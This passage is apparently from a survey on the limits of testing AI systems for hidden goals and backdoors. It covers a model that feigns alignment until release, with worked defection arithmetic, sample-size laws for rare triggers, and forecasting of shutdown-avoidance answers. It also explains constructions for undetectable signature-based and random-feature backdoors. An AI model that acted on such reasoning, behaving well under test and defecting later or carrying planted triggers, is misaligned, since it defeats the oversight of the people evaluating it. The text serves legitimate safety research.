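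Observing two agents with the same reward function but different discount factors or transition probabilities can resolve this ambiguity. Cao and colleagues prove that the two policies together usually determine the reward up to an added constant, provided the settings differ enough. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains the failure in terms of shaping. If one potential in the first environment and another in the second produce the same altered reward, the observations cannot rule that reward out. Even when the theorem applies, small errors in the estimated policies can cause large errors in the reward if the settings are too similar.

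### Approved now, different later

These experiments work only if the agent acts on its goal in every environment the experimenter builds. Suppose one model's goal is to do the task well, and another's is to win approval now and act differently later. In a well-designed test, doing the task well also earns approval, so both models act the same way. If the second model recognised every environment as a test, it would do the task well in all of them, even if there were hundreds. The experimenter would then infer the first model's reward function for both, and nothing in the data would look inconsistent.

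The second model is still pursuing its goal, but in a larger environment than the one the tester has described. The tester treats each experiment as complete in itself, but the model is using it as a step towards release. The model behaves well because approval leads to release, and changing the task does not change that.

Suppose that defecting during testing is worth 1 to the model but leads to retraining that removes its goal, and that defecting after release is worth 10. If release is N steps away and the model's discount factor is γ, waiting is worth 10γᴺ. With a discount factor of 0.9 and ten steps to go, that is about 3.5, so the model waits. With thirty steps, it is about 0.4, so the model defects at once. Cao and colleagues' result would help in principle, because a copy with a much lower discount factor would reveal the goal. But testers don't know a trained model's discount factor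 and have no direct way to set it. They could extend the testing period or make the model believe release has already happened, but both methods depend on what the model believes.

Cao and colleagues also prove that, for tasks of fixed length, observers cannot identify the reward unless every state can be reached from the starting state. If "after release" is a state that no test can produce, observers cannot learn its reward from the agent's behaviour in other states.

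*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes Chameleon, a model that complies when a prompt contains explicit signs of evaluation but behaves differently when a prompt with the same meaning lacks them. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning was enough to produce it. A tester who removed the signs would notice the difference, so the example shows a weakness of recognisable tests.

### Is correct prediction enough?

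A developer might reply that safety depends on what a model does, so testers need to predict its behaviour and can ignore its true goal. Much of the ambiguity then stops mattering, because rescaled and shaped rewards predict the same optimal behaviour everywhere, and so does a planner and reward pair with both signs reversed. The sign matters for a machine meant to give people what they want, but not for predicting what an agent will do next. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also finds that learning a reward that works in unknown environments requires weaker conditions than identifying the reward fully.

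The reply does not help with the two models above, because they act differently after release. Cao and colleagues make a similar point by citing the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 criticism of economic forecasts. People adapt their decisions to government policy, so a pattern in their past behaviour may disappear when the policy changes. To predict their response, a forecaster needs to know what they are trying to achieve.

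In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) study how much behaviour can reveal about an agent's choices in new conditions. They make the favourable assumptions that the agent maximises a known quantity and correctly predicts the effects of its actions in the training environment. In their example, a medical system chooses between treatments A and B for patients with one of two blood pressure levels. Testers know exactly how often each treatment succeeds at each level. Some patients then start taking another drug that fixes their blood pressure at one level.

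Two models of the world can fit all the training data and still disagree about these patients. In one, B succeeds 80 per cent of the time and A 20 per cent. In the other, B succeeds 40 per cent of the time and A 80 per cent. The data do not show whether patients who naturally had that blood pressure also differed from the others in some way that affected their treatment. The system will choose the treatment its own model favours, and testers cannot tell which model that is. The data do narrow the possible range for the system's estimate of B's advantage over A, from between −1 and 1 to between −0.4 and 0.8.

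The bounds are tighter when the data come from several environments or when the new condition was common in training. As the condition becomes rarer in training, the bounds that Bellot and colleagues derive widen to the full range, and testers can no longer rule out any choice. The condition "after release" never occurs during testing. If the agent knows that part of its environment has changed but not how, testers can't rule out any choice from its past behaviour.

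Bellot and colleagues then allow the system to maximise a different quantity that only correlates with the one testers observe. If at least 90 per cent of the successes that testers see also count as successes for the system, the range in the medical example is −0.64 to 0.82. If testers assume nothing about how the two quantities are related, the range is again −1 to 1. Correctly predicting what a model does after release would be enough for safety, but such a prediction therefore requires an assumption about the model's goal that its behaviour in tests cannot confirm.

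### Language models

Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the model has a goal, and it isn't obvious that every language model does. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) examines this question using internal representations as well as behaviour. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) suggests using psychologists' models of how people infer each other's intentions as another check on learned rewards.

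Other researchers try to reconstruct the reward that a model learned during reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's preferences between responses guide training. *Learning from Failures* (2025) notes that earlier reconstructions treated all preference pairs alike and had the usual ambiguity. Its method gives failures a special role in learning the reward. The paper claims that this reduces the ambiguity, but not that it removes it.

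*IR$^3$* (2026) compares a tuned model with the original model before tuning. For each prompt, the method mixes one response from the tuned model with several from the original, and trains a separate network to pick out the tuned model's response. The network's scores estimate how much tuning changed the probability of each response. If tuning made one response ten times as likely and left another unchanged, the first should score higher by about 2.3, the natural logarithm of 10.

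The paper acknowledges that several reward functions can produce the same policy. The scores also depend on which prompts the researchers sample. If the tuned model defects only on a trigger absent from those prompts, the network learns nothing about the defection and can only extrapolate from responses that people approved of. A later section describes how auditors have searched for hidden objectives in models trained to have them.

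## How many tests it takes to find rare bad behaviour

If two hypotheses disagree on a fraction ε of inputs, a large enough random sample will probably include an input on which they disagree, and a short calculation gives the required sample size.

### The 1/ε law

A random question misses every trigger with probability 1 − ε. For independent questions these probabilities multiply, so m questions all miss with probability (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm). To draw at least one trigger with probability 1 − η, a tester therefore needs about

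m = ln(1/η) / ε

questions. For 95 per cent detection, η is 0.05 and ln(1/η) is almost exactly 3, so the number is about 3/ε.

| ε | Tests for 95 per cent detection | Tests for 99 per cent detection | Triggers met at a million uses a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,600 | 1,000 a day |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 4.6 million | 1 a day |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 4.6 billion | 1 every 2.7 years |

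The last column assumes that users' questions come from the same distribution as the tests. If ε is one in a million, a service that answers a million questions a day takes three days to answer as many questions as the 95 per cent test uses, and its users meet the first trigger after about one day on average. A test of a million questions has a 37 per cent chance of missing every trigger.

By the same formula, if m questions produce no false answer, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that ε is below 3/m. After 10,000 questions with no false answer, that limit is 3 in 10,000, so a model used a million times a day could still give nearly 300 false answers daily.

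*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar et al., 2018) gives the example of a self-driving car company that decides one accident outweighs the benefits of 100 million miles without one. The car is worth releasing only if it causes fewer than one accident per 100 million miles. To be reasonably confident of that, the company would have to drive at least 100 million test miles.

These numbers hold only if the tester recognises every false answer. If a grader notices only half of them, the number of tests needed doubles. A grader may also flag correct answers by mistake. If ε is one in a million and the grader wrongly flags one correct answer in 10,000, then 3 million tests produce about 300 false alarms and three real detections, and someone has to tell them apart.

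### Rare in testing, common in use

Triggers other than late dates can also be rare in testing and common in use. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives the example of a car tested on few snowy days whose owner drives only in a snowy region. In this single-author preprint, ε is the trigger's probability in testing and δ is its probability in use. (This δ is unrelated to the one in PAC learning.) Each answer has a loss between 0 (harmless) and 1, and L is the difference in average loss between triggers and other inputs. A model's risk is its average loss in use.

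Srivastava compares a safe model with an unsafe one that behaves identically except on triggers. In use, their risks differ by at least δL. In a test of m random inputs, the unsafe model meets no trigger with probability (1 − ε)ᵐ, and the test records of the two models are then the same. The tester has to give both models the same estimate, which cannot be close to both risks. Whatever method the tester uses, its expected error on at least one of the two models is therefore at least

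(δL/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ.

Suppose ε is one in a million, δ is one half and L is 1, so the two risks differ by 0.5. The bound is then 0.11 after 100,000 tests and 0.006 after 3 million. Srivastava counts an error only when the estimate falls on the wrong side of the midpoint between the two risks. Counting the full size of every error would double the bound, because when the records are identical, the errors on the two models add up to at least δL and so average at least δL/2.

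The bound depends on δ only because the tester has no inputs from actual use. If δ is one half, ten random inputs from use would include at least one trigger 99.9 per cent of the time. A trial release to a few hundred users can therefore reveal bad behaviour that a million laboratory tests miss, as long as the trigger already appears in those users' inputs. The trial would not reveal bad behaviour triggered only by a later year.

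### Choosing the questions

Srivastava's second theorem shows that choosing questions deliberately instead of at random doesn't help testers find triggers that someone has scattered randomly. This holds even if they type in odd dates, follow up a strange answer, or write questions that no customer would send.

Suppose every possible input has a hidden random number between 0 and 1, and the triggers are the inputs whose number is below ε. The answers so far give no information about the next input's number, so each new input has chance ε of being a trigger, whichever one the tester picks. The chance that m inputs include a trigger is therefore at most mε.

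A model could not store a separate random number for every input, but it could compute the numbers from a polynomial with random coefficients. Eleven outputs determine a polynomial of degree 10, but ten outputs give no information about the eleventh. More generally, the outputs of such a polynomial of degree m − 1 look perfectly random to anyone who tests only m inputs.

From this Srivastava derives a lower bound of (εL/4)(1 − mε) on the error of adaptive testers. This is much weaker than the first bound because it contains ε in place of δ. With ε at one in a million and L at 1, it is at most one in four million. A tester who declared the model safe without asking anything would be wrong by only about one in a million on average. Randomly scattered triggers have the same average probability under every input distribution, including the one the model meets in use, so they cannot be rare in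 testing and common afterwards unless someone steers the inputs towards them. Srivastava acknowledges this limit. The theorem matters for failures so serious that one in a million is too many, but it does not show that an adaptive tester would miss a large risk.

Srivastava's third theorem gets a large risk by adding someone who knows where the triggers are. It uses a trapdoor one-way function, which anyone holding a secret, called the trapdoor, can reverse. Each input has two parts, and the model defects if applying the function to the second part gives the first. A random pair of n-bit strings matches with probability 2⁻ⁿ. In use, someone with the trapdoor supplies a matching second part every time, so δ is 1. An efficient tester who cannot see inside the model would have to reverse the function or guess, so their chance of finding a match is negligible.

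The theorem fails if the tester can compute the function forwards, for example after reading it from the model's weights. The tester could then choose any second part and compute the first part from it to get a trigger. Triggers based on digital signatures, which the next section explains, do not have this weakness. Against a black-box tester, the result doesn't need cryptography. If a model defects only on inputs that contain a random 100-bit password, a tester who asks a billion questions has a chance below one in 10²⁰ of finding the password, while someone who knows it can trigger the defection whenever they want.

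### A probe for the trigger condition

Srivastava's last theorem gives the tester white-box access in the form of a probe, a procedure that examines the model's internal state on an input and reports whether the trigger condition holds. Suppose the probe is right about a fraction s of triggers and a fraction t of other inputs. Its quality is q = s + t − 1, which is 1 for a perfect probe and 0 for a guess. To estimate the risk in use to within a tolerance τ, with failure probability η, the theorem requires

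18 ln(12/η) / (q²τ²)

samples from use and the same number from testing. For a probe that is right 90 per cent of the time on both kinds of input, a tolerance of 0.05 and 95 per cent confidence, that is about 62,000 of each. The formula does not contain ε, which suggests that a probe gets round the 1/ε law.

That conclusion generously assumes that somebody already knows how often the probe recognises triggers nobody has found, and that the tester has samples from use. A tester who has those samples and can score the model's answers doesn't need a probe, because a standard inequality guarantees that the average score of about 740 answers is accurate to the same tolerance with the same confidence.

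The proof also contains an error, because its estimate of the loss on triggers is biased. Suppose 1 per cent of inputs are triggers with a loss of 1 and all other inputs have a loss of 0. With the 90 per cent probe, the method's estimate of the trigger loss tends towards 0.09 as the samples grow, although the true value is 1. Internal evidence may well help with rare triggers, but this theorem does not prove that it does.

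### Searching where failures are likely

Most failures cluster in similar situations. A car that crashes on one sharp bend will probably crash on similar ones, so testers who know this can concentrate on sharp bends. Uesato and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind automated this kind of search in two simulations. In one, a trained agent had to drive a car around a track without hitting the walls, and in the other, an agent had to keep a humanoid body standing.

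After 300,000 training runs, the humanoid agent fell about once in every 110,000 runs from random starting positions. Learning to predict falls from the final agent's own record would have required many falls, and collecting them would have taken more runs than the training did. Uesato and colleagues instead used records from earlier in training, when the agent fell more often, to train a network to predict the chance of a fall from the starting position. They then drew a batch of random starting positions, ran the final agent only from the one with the highest predicted chance of a fall, and repeated this until the agent fell.

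Across five humanoid agents, the guided search cut the median number of runs needed to find a fall from 110,000 to 33, and the median speed-up was 3,100-fold. In the driving task, it cut the median from 1,000 runs to 5, with a median speed-up of 198-fold. Random testing of the humanoid would have taken about 77 hours to find one fall. The guided search took six minutes, after 70 minutes of training the predictor.

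To estimate how often failures happen, rather than just find one, Uesato and colleagues used importance sampling, which draws dangerous cases more often than they occur in reality and then corrects for it. If a starting position comes up ten times as often in the test as in reality, each fall from it counts as a tenth of a fall. The corrected average is right in expectation if the test can draw every case that could fail. For the humanoid, 15,000 runs were enough to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three 95 per cent of the time, compared with 510,000 runs for random testing. This 34-fold gain is much smaller than the gain for finding a single fall, because an accurate estimate has to cover all the ways of falling.

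Random tests also failed to show which agents were safer. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent from different stages of training, and 36 of them never fell in random tests. The predictor helped them choose a version that was more than three times as reliable as the one they chose using random tests.

The method assumes that weaker versions of an agent fail in ways related to the final version's failures. Uesato and colleagues say the method is insufficient when this assumption doesn't hold, and a deliberately isolated trigger breaks it. Earlier versions fall because some starting positions are hard, so the predictor learns what makes a position hard. If a backdoor makes the agent fall from one easy position, the predictor ranks that position as safe and the search avoids it. Importance sampling would then draw the trigger even less often than random testing does.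 Uesato and colleagues suggest running random tests alongside the guided ones, which requires at most about twice as many tests as random testing alone. For an isolated trigger, the number of tests needed then follows the 1/ε law again.

### Estimating a probability without finding an example

A tester can sometimes estimate the probability of a failure that no search turns up. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies this problem and gives the example of SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles any input into 256 bits. Nobody knows a feasible way to find an input that produces a given output. But the outputs look random, so anyone can estimate the probability of a given output as 2⁻²⁵⁶.

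Wu and Hilton tested three small Transformers, with one, two and four layers, which read tokens (words or parts of words) and choose the next one. They fed the networks eight kinds of random text, such as strings of hexadecimal digits, Spanish words and fragments of computer code, and estimated how often each network's first choice would be a particular unlikely token. They measured the true probabilities by running about 4.3 billion random inputs for each network and kind of text. They compared the methods on tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They allowed each method only 65,536 runs of the network, so with simple random sampling the chosen token would almost always have failed to appear.

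Two of the methods use importance sampling. They calculate how changing each input token would affect the target token's score, and more often sample tokens that would raise it. One method treats each position separately, while the other changes one token at a time, so it can also find combinations of tokens that together raise the score.

The other approach, activation extrapolation, estimates the target token's probability without looking for inputs that produce it. Its main version runs the network on many random inputs and records the activations (the network's internal numbers) just before the output layer. It splits each record into two parts that are uncorrelated across the inputs, then pairs every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 records into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the method counts how many of them would produce the target token. The estimate is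 accurate only if the two parts are independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated.

Importance sampling gave the best estimates, followed by the method that used artificial records. A simpler extrapolation, which assumed a bell curve, did little better than giving the same estimate every time. Wu and Hilton still consider activation methods more promising for the hardest cases, because importance sampling gives an estimate of zero when it finds no example.

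In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) found that estimates of zero are common for the rarest tokens. Wu and Hilton had dealt with these zeros by fitting a correction to each method's estimates, but this requires the true probabilities, which a tester would not have. Parulekar and Liu therefore scored the uncorrected estimates with a measure that can handle zeros.

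They also tested a new activation method that reaches a rare event in stages. A probability of one in a billion is the product of nine probabilities of one in ten, each easy to measure. The method starts with a set of artificial activations and keeps those that come closest to producing the target token. It then copies and varies these, raises the standard and repeats. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, this method beat all the earlier ones on the one-layer and four-layer networks and tied with the artificial records on the two-layer one. When underestimates counted more heavily, the artificial records did better than the new method because they tend to overestimate, which a safety tester might prefer.

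The evidence for activation methods is still limited. All these results come from networks of at most four layers, random text and single tokens. Even the "true" probabilities are uncertain at the low end, since an event with a probability of one in a billion occurs only about four times in 4.3 billion samples. Parulekar and Liu warn that the activations their method finds may not correspond to any possible text, and they do not claim that its estimates guarantee safety.

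Wu and Hilton suggest deceptive alignment as a possible application. A tester could design an input distribution broad enough to give at least a tiny probability to every input the model might receive after release, then estimate the probability of a catastrophic output under that distribution. The tester would have to define a catastrophe strictly enough that no model could cause one by accident.

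Current methods would probably miss an isolated trigger in such a test. Importance sampling needs inputs that come progressively closer to producing the bad output. If a model defects only on a complete password, an input with 99 of the 100 bits correct can get the same answer as one with none correct, so the answers don't guide the search towards the password. Activation extrapolation needs some sign of the behaviour in the activation records it starts from. If the part of the network that detects the password is inactive on every sampled input, recombining the records never activates it, and the estimate reflects only the ordinary variation in the model's answers.

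A method that worked directly from the weights might do better. Parulekar and Liu mention a 2026 method by Wilson Wu and colleagues that estimates a network's average output without running it on any samples, and sometimes beats sampling even for rare events. So far it applies only to networks with random weights. A backdoored network has been changed in a specific way, and the estimate would have to take that change into account.

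### Forecasting from small probabilities

Language models usually sample their answers at random, so a question can get 999 safe answers and then a harmful one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at Anthropic, uses this randomness to predict failures that a test has not yet produced. In the paper, a question's elicitation probability is the probability that it produces the unwanted behaviour. Even a test in which every answer is safe can show that some questions are more likely than others to produce that behaviour.

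The method extrapolates from the worst questions in the test. Suppose the worst question in a typical hundred has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶, and the worst in a typical thousand has 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, or to two thirds of its size. If it shrinks by the same proportion with each further tenfold increase in the number of questions, the worst of 10,000 will have an exponent of about 2.7, or a probability of 0.2 per cent, and the worst of a million will have a probability of about 6.5 per cent. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit this relationship to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test, and justify it with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that describes how the largest values in a sample grow with sample size.

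In Jones and colleagues' main experiment, another model wrote 100,000 questions for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, all designed to get instructions for making it. They used between 100 and 1,000 questions to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time, but some were much further off, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude. A simpler method, which fitted a standard curve to all the test questions, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It underestimated the true value 72 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the method based on the questions with the highest probabilities.

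In a second experiment, on behaviour closer to defection, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 sets of instructions like those a business might give its AI assistant. They measured how likely each set was to make a model choose an answer that involved seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. The forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.05 on average. In the cases that matter most, where no instructions in the test had made the bad answer the more likely one, the average error was 0.14, only slightly better than the simpler method's 0.18. The questions were multiple-choice, and Jones and colleagues note that a model may act differently in open-ended tasks.

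A harmful answer that is very unlikely on any one question can also become likely over many questions. If 100,000 users each ask a question that has one chance in 100,000 of producing a harmful answer, the probability of at least one harmful answer is 63 per cent.

For most of these experiments, Jones and colleagues could calculate the probability of a particular answer directly from the model. When many different answers would count as harmful, the tester has to sample answers instead, and the 1/ε law also applies to repeated answers to a single question. If a question elicits a harmful answer with probability one in a million, the tester needs about 3 million answers to detect it.

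Several papers try to reduce the number of tests needed. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) alters the model's activations so that it gives harmful answers more often, then corrects for the change with importance sampling. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, leave the model unchanged and repeatedly shift sampling towards partial answers that seem to be heading for a harmful ending. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) offers a general toolkit for generating rare answers, estimating their probability and calculating the error. These methods reduce the sampling needed to measure how a model answers the questions the tester has. They don't help if the model answers all of those questions truthfully and misbehaves only on one that nobody has thought to ask.

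The forecasts also assume that the questions in use come from the same distribution as those in the test, and that the rest of the tail follows the pattern of the ten worst results. Jones and colleagues did not test a change of distribution, and their experiments had at most about a thousand times as many questions in use as in the test. Ordinary jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training) seem to fit the second assumption well enough, because they range from nearly useless to very effective, with many degrees in between.

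An isolated trigger doesn't produce such a range of probabilities. The elicitation probability can be practically zero for every question without the trigger and close to 1 for every question with it, so the worst questions in the test help predict ordinary mistakes but not the backdoor.

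## Backdoors that no efficient tester can trigger

Late dates may appear in only one test question in a million, but a tester who suspects them can type one in and get a false answer. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, if a standard cryptographic assumption holds, a dishonest supplier can choose a trigger condition for which no efficient tester can find even one triggering input, with or without the model's weights. The supplier can still quickly turn any input into one that triggers the backdoor.

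### The definition

The formal definition involves three efficient procedures. Train, the honest one, takes samples from a data distribution D and returns a classifier f. Backdoor takes the same kind of samples and returns a classifier g together with a secret key. Activate takes an ordinary input x and the key, and returns an altered input x′. If the classifiers answer either 1 or −1, x′ must satisfy

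distance(x, x′) ≤ r and g(x′) = −g(x),

where r is a fixed limit on how much Activate may change. In the loan example, x is a customer's application and x′ is the same application with a few digits of the amount changed. For models that return any number between −1 and 1, the key holder also tells Activate which extreme the output should be close to.

The backdoor is undetectable if, for every data distribution, the classifiers from Backdoor and Train are computationally indistinguishable. Black-box undetectability requires this only for testers with black-box access, and white-box undetectability also requires it for testers with white-box access. The definition implies that Backdoor's classifiers are about as accurate as Train's. If Train returned accurate classifiers and Backdoor returned poor ones, a tester could tell them apart with a few hundred labelled examples.

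### Digital signatures

The first construction in the paper uses digital signatures, which people normally use to prove where a message came from. For example, a phone installs a software update only if it has a valid signature from the phone's maker. The maker uses a secret signing key to compute a signature for each message. Anyone who has the verification key, which can be public, can check whether a signature fits a message.

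Cryptographers define the security of a signature scheme against a forger who has the verification key and can ask the signer to sign any messages the forger chooses. The scheme is strongly unforgeable if any efficient forger has only a negligible chance of producing a valid message-signature pair that the signer did not supply. A new valid signature for a message the signer has already signed also counts as a forgery.

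Every message has a valid signature, so a forger with unlimited time could find it by checking every possible signature. Signature schemes are therefore secure only against forgers with limited computing time. Naor and Yung in 1989 and Rompel in 1990 showed that anyone with a one-way function can build a secure signature scheme. Rompel also showed that secure signatures cannot exist without one-way functions.

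### Finding a trigger means forging a signature

In the construction, Backdoor trains an ordinary model f and generates a signing key and a verification key. The supplier keeps the signing key as the secret backdoor key, and the verification key is part of the backdoored model g. This model treats part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, g gives the output that the key holder wants. Otherwise, it gives the same output as f. To activate the backdoor, the supplier signs the message and puts the signature in the part of the input reserved for it.

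This changes at most n + 1 bits of the input, where n is the length of a signature and the extra bit encodes the desired output. With a 512-bit signature and an input of a million bits, at most 513 bits change, or about 0.05 per cent. Backdoor can add the check to any finished model without using the training data, so searching that data for signs of tampering would find nothing.

The theorem is that if one-way functions exist, every training procedure has a backdoor of this kind that is black-box undetectable and non-replicable (a property explained below). The proof supposes that some efficient tester can find an input on which f and g differ, with probability p, and shows how a forger could use that tester. The forger starts with someone else's verification key and does the following:

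1. Train a model f honestly.
2. Build g from f and the verification key, which does not require the signing key.
3. Give the tester both models, including their weights.
4. Wait for the tester to return an input on which they differ.

The two models differ only on inputs that carry a valid signature. The forger can therefore extract from the tester's answer a signature that the signer never made. The forger succeeds with probability p, so p must be negligible if the scheme is unforgeable.

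Because the forger hands over the weights, the argument also applies to white-box testers. A bank that had the clean model f and compared its answers with those of g would still find no difference.

Black-box undetectability follows from the same argument. A tester who can only query the models gets identical answers from f and g until a query is a trigger. The tester's distinguishing advantage is therefore at most the probability of making such a query, which is negligible. If random inputs from D were triggers noticeably often, a forger could find a valid signature by repeatedly drawing inputs from D. So ε must also be negligible, and the accuracy of g is within a negligible amount of that of f.

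### Rare triggers and hard triggers

A guided search, like the one for the humanoid's falls, can need far fewer tests than the 1/ε law suggests, because similar inputs tend to fail in similar ways. A signature trigger gives the search no such pattern to follow. On every input without a valid signature, g returns exactly what f returns. Since f was finished before the keys existed, these answers contain no information about the signing key.

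Signature triggers are also extremely rare, but what makes them hard to find is that the tester has no efficient way to compute a valid signature. Suppose each message has exactly one valid 512-bit signature. Only about one input in 10¹⁵⁴ then carries a valid signature, but every input differs from some trigger in at most 513 bits. A white-box tester knows roughly where the nearest trigger is and can check any candidate without running the rest of the model.

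Cryptographers typically design signature schemes so that forging a signature by the best known method takes about 2¹²⁸ steps, or about 10²² years at a billion steps a second. The 2¹²⁸ figure comes from known attacks on particular schemes, not from the theorem.

Signatures also avoid the limitations of the triggers that Srivastava describes. Randomly scattered triggers do little harm on average, whereas the holder of a signing key can turn every input in use into a trigger. A tester who can compute the trapdoor function forwards can also make triggers. The corresponding computation for signatures is verification, which does not help anyone produce a signature.

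### Seeing triggers does not help to make more

A secret password would also defeat a black-box tester. But if the model contains the password, anyone who can read the weights can use it. The supplier could instead store only a scrambled version, computed with a one-way function. The model can then check a password by scrambling it and comparing the result with the stored version, and a reader of the weights cannot recover the original. But anyone who sees the password in use can reuse it, because the same password works in every input.

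| Trigger condition | Can a reader of the weights make a trigger? | Can someone who has seen one trigger make others? |
|---|---|---|
| A password, stored openly | Yes | Yes |
| A password, stored only in scrambled form | No | Yes |
| A valid signature for the rest of the input | No | No |

A signature is valid only for the message it was made for, so copying it into a different input does not trigger the backdoor. In the loan example, a customer who buys one altered application cannot work out how to alter a friend's. Investigators who seize a thousand altered applications can block them but cannot use them to produce another.

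Goldwasser and colleagues define this property, non-replicability, by comparing two observers. Both have the complete model g and try to produce two nearby inputs on which g gives different outputs. The first can also request triggers made from any inputs, but cannot use those triggers in its answer. The backdoor is non-replicable if, for every efficient first observer, there is an efficient second observer whose probability of success differs by at most a negligible amount. The definition compares observers because many classifiers without a backdoor also have nearby inputs with different outputs.

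In the proof, the second observer imitates the supplier by generating a new pair of keys, putting the new verification key into a copy of g, and running the first observer's procedure on that copy. Whenever the procedure needs a trigger, the second observer makes one with the new signing key. The final pair of inputs cannot contain a new valid signature, because that would be a forgery. The difference in outputs must therefore come from f, so the same pair also works on the original g.

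The definition for classifiers, read literally, bars received triggers from only one of the two places in the final pair. The first observer could therefore put a received trigger in the other place, next to the input it was made from, and succeed every time. The proof works if the definition bars received triggers from both places.

Non-replicability also means that only someone with the key can use the backdoor. If the supplier lost the signing key before using it, g would in practice behave like f, because nobody could produce an input on which the two differ.

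### The check is visible in the weights

A white-box tester may still be able to work out that g has a backdoor. The theorem does not rule this out, and Goldwasser and colleagues, who make no attempt to hide the verification step, acknowledge it. The tester could find a component that compares part of each input with a fixed key and takes control of the output if the check succeeds. It is hard to think of a legitimate reason for a loan classifier to contain such a component.

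The tester could then conclude that triggers exist, since every message has a valid signature, and still be unable to produce one. In practice, detecting the backdoor this way depends on how well people can read neural networks, whose parts are not labelled. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that some signature schemes would blend in with the rest of a network, but they could not prove that such a backdoor would be undetectable to someone with the weights.

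The next section's backdoors for networks with random features do have such a proof, but they are replicable. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a backdoor in a natural training procedure could be both non-replicable and white-box undetectable. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) combines signatures with obfuscation to get both properties for obfuscated networks, and extends the approach to language models.

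### What a failed attack shows

Developers often test a model by having people or other models search for inputs that make it misbehave. In adversarial training, they then train the model on the inputs found. An efficient search of a model with a signature backdoor almost always has the same result as it would on the clean model. A failed search is therefore practically no evidence that the backdoor is absent, even if the search was long and the attackers were skilled. Adversarial training doesn't help either, because the search almost never finds a trigger to train on.

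The AI safety post *some thoughts about deceptive mesaoptimization* gives a similar example without a dishonest supplier. Its model behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number whose factors nobody has published. Even an adversary who understands the model perfectly cannot make it misbehave without factoring the number. If somebody publishes the factors after the model's release, the model will encounter its trigger. Anyone can then copy the trigger, so this example lacks non-replicability.

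The post suggests letting the adversary make small changes to the model's internals, such as switching on the bad behaviour directly. It assumes that an aligned model would be harder to corrupt this way. That may be true of complicated behaviour such as deceiving people, but it is false for a loan classifier, because reversing the sign of the final output turns every approval into a refusal whether or not the model has a backdoor.

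Searches can also fail because the attacks are too weak. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023) tested attacks on language models in cases where an input that would produce the bad output was guaranteed to exist. The best text-based attacks of the time failed to find it. The paper conjectured that better attacks would succeed, so a failed search with weak attacks is weak evidence that no such input exists. For signature triggers, however, a better attack would help only if it could forge signatures.

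### Certified robustness

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly in order to change a classifier's output. Some training methods aim to produce classifiers that have no adversarial examples within a chosen distance. Goldwasser and colleagues take Train in their theorem to be an ideal method that always achieves this. If its guarantee covers changes as large as those Activate makes, the honest classifier f has no adversarial examples within that distance, while every input to the backdoored classifier g has one. No efficient black-box test can tell the two classifiers apart.

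Suppose an efficient black-box certifier, which can only query classifiers, certifies 95 per cent of those that the ideal method produces. It must also certify about 95 per cent of the backdoored ones, and all of those certificates are false. Any such certifier that almost never issues a false certificate must also refuse almost all the classifiers that the ideal method produces.

Robustness could instead be defined to mean that attackers cannot find adversarial examples, even if some exist. Goldwasser and colleagues note that Garg, Jha and others used signatures in 2020 to build classifiers with this weaker property. By that definition, g is as robust as f against everyone without the key. The bank, however, is worried about the supplier, who has the key.

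White-box certifiers avoid this problem. A certifier that proves a statement about the weights cannot prove that g is robust, because g is not, but it could still certify f, whose weights contain no signature check. To extend the obstacle to white-box certifiers, Goldwasser and colleagues need a backdoor that leaves no recognisable difference in the weights.

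## Backdoors that stay hidden when the weights are open

Goldwasser and colleagues found such a backdoor for networks whose first layer is random by design. In 2007 Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht showed that a simple model can learn complicated rules if it first passes each input through many random functions, known as random features, and then trains only the weights that combine the results. With cosines as the random functions, the classifier computes

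h(x) = sign( Σᵢ wᵢ cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ)) ).

Here ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries in gᵢ and x. The trainer draws each entry of gᵢ from a standard normal distribution and each bᵢ uniformly between 0 and 1, then trains only the output weights wᵢ.

A dishonest trainer can follow this procedure on the customer's data and cheat only when drawing the gᵢ. The trainer chooses a secret vector v, the key, and draws each gᵢ so that ⟨gᵢ, v⟩ is very close to a whole number plus one half. Adding v to an input then moves the angle of each cosine by about half a turn, plus some number of full turns, which reverses the cosine's sign. Every term in the sum changes sign, so the sum does too, and a refused loan becomes an approved one. This works for any output weights, including those from training methods meant to resist small changes to the input. It can fail only for inputs so close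 to the decision boundary that the small deviations from one half matter.

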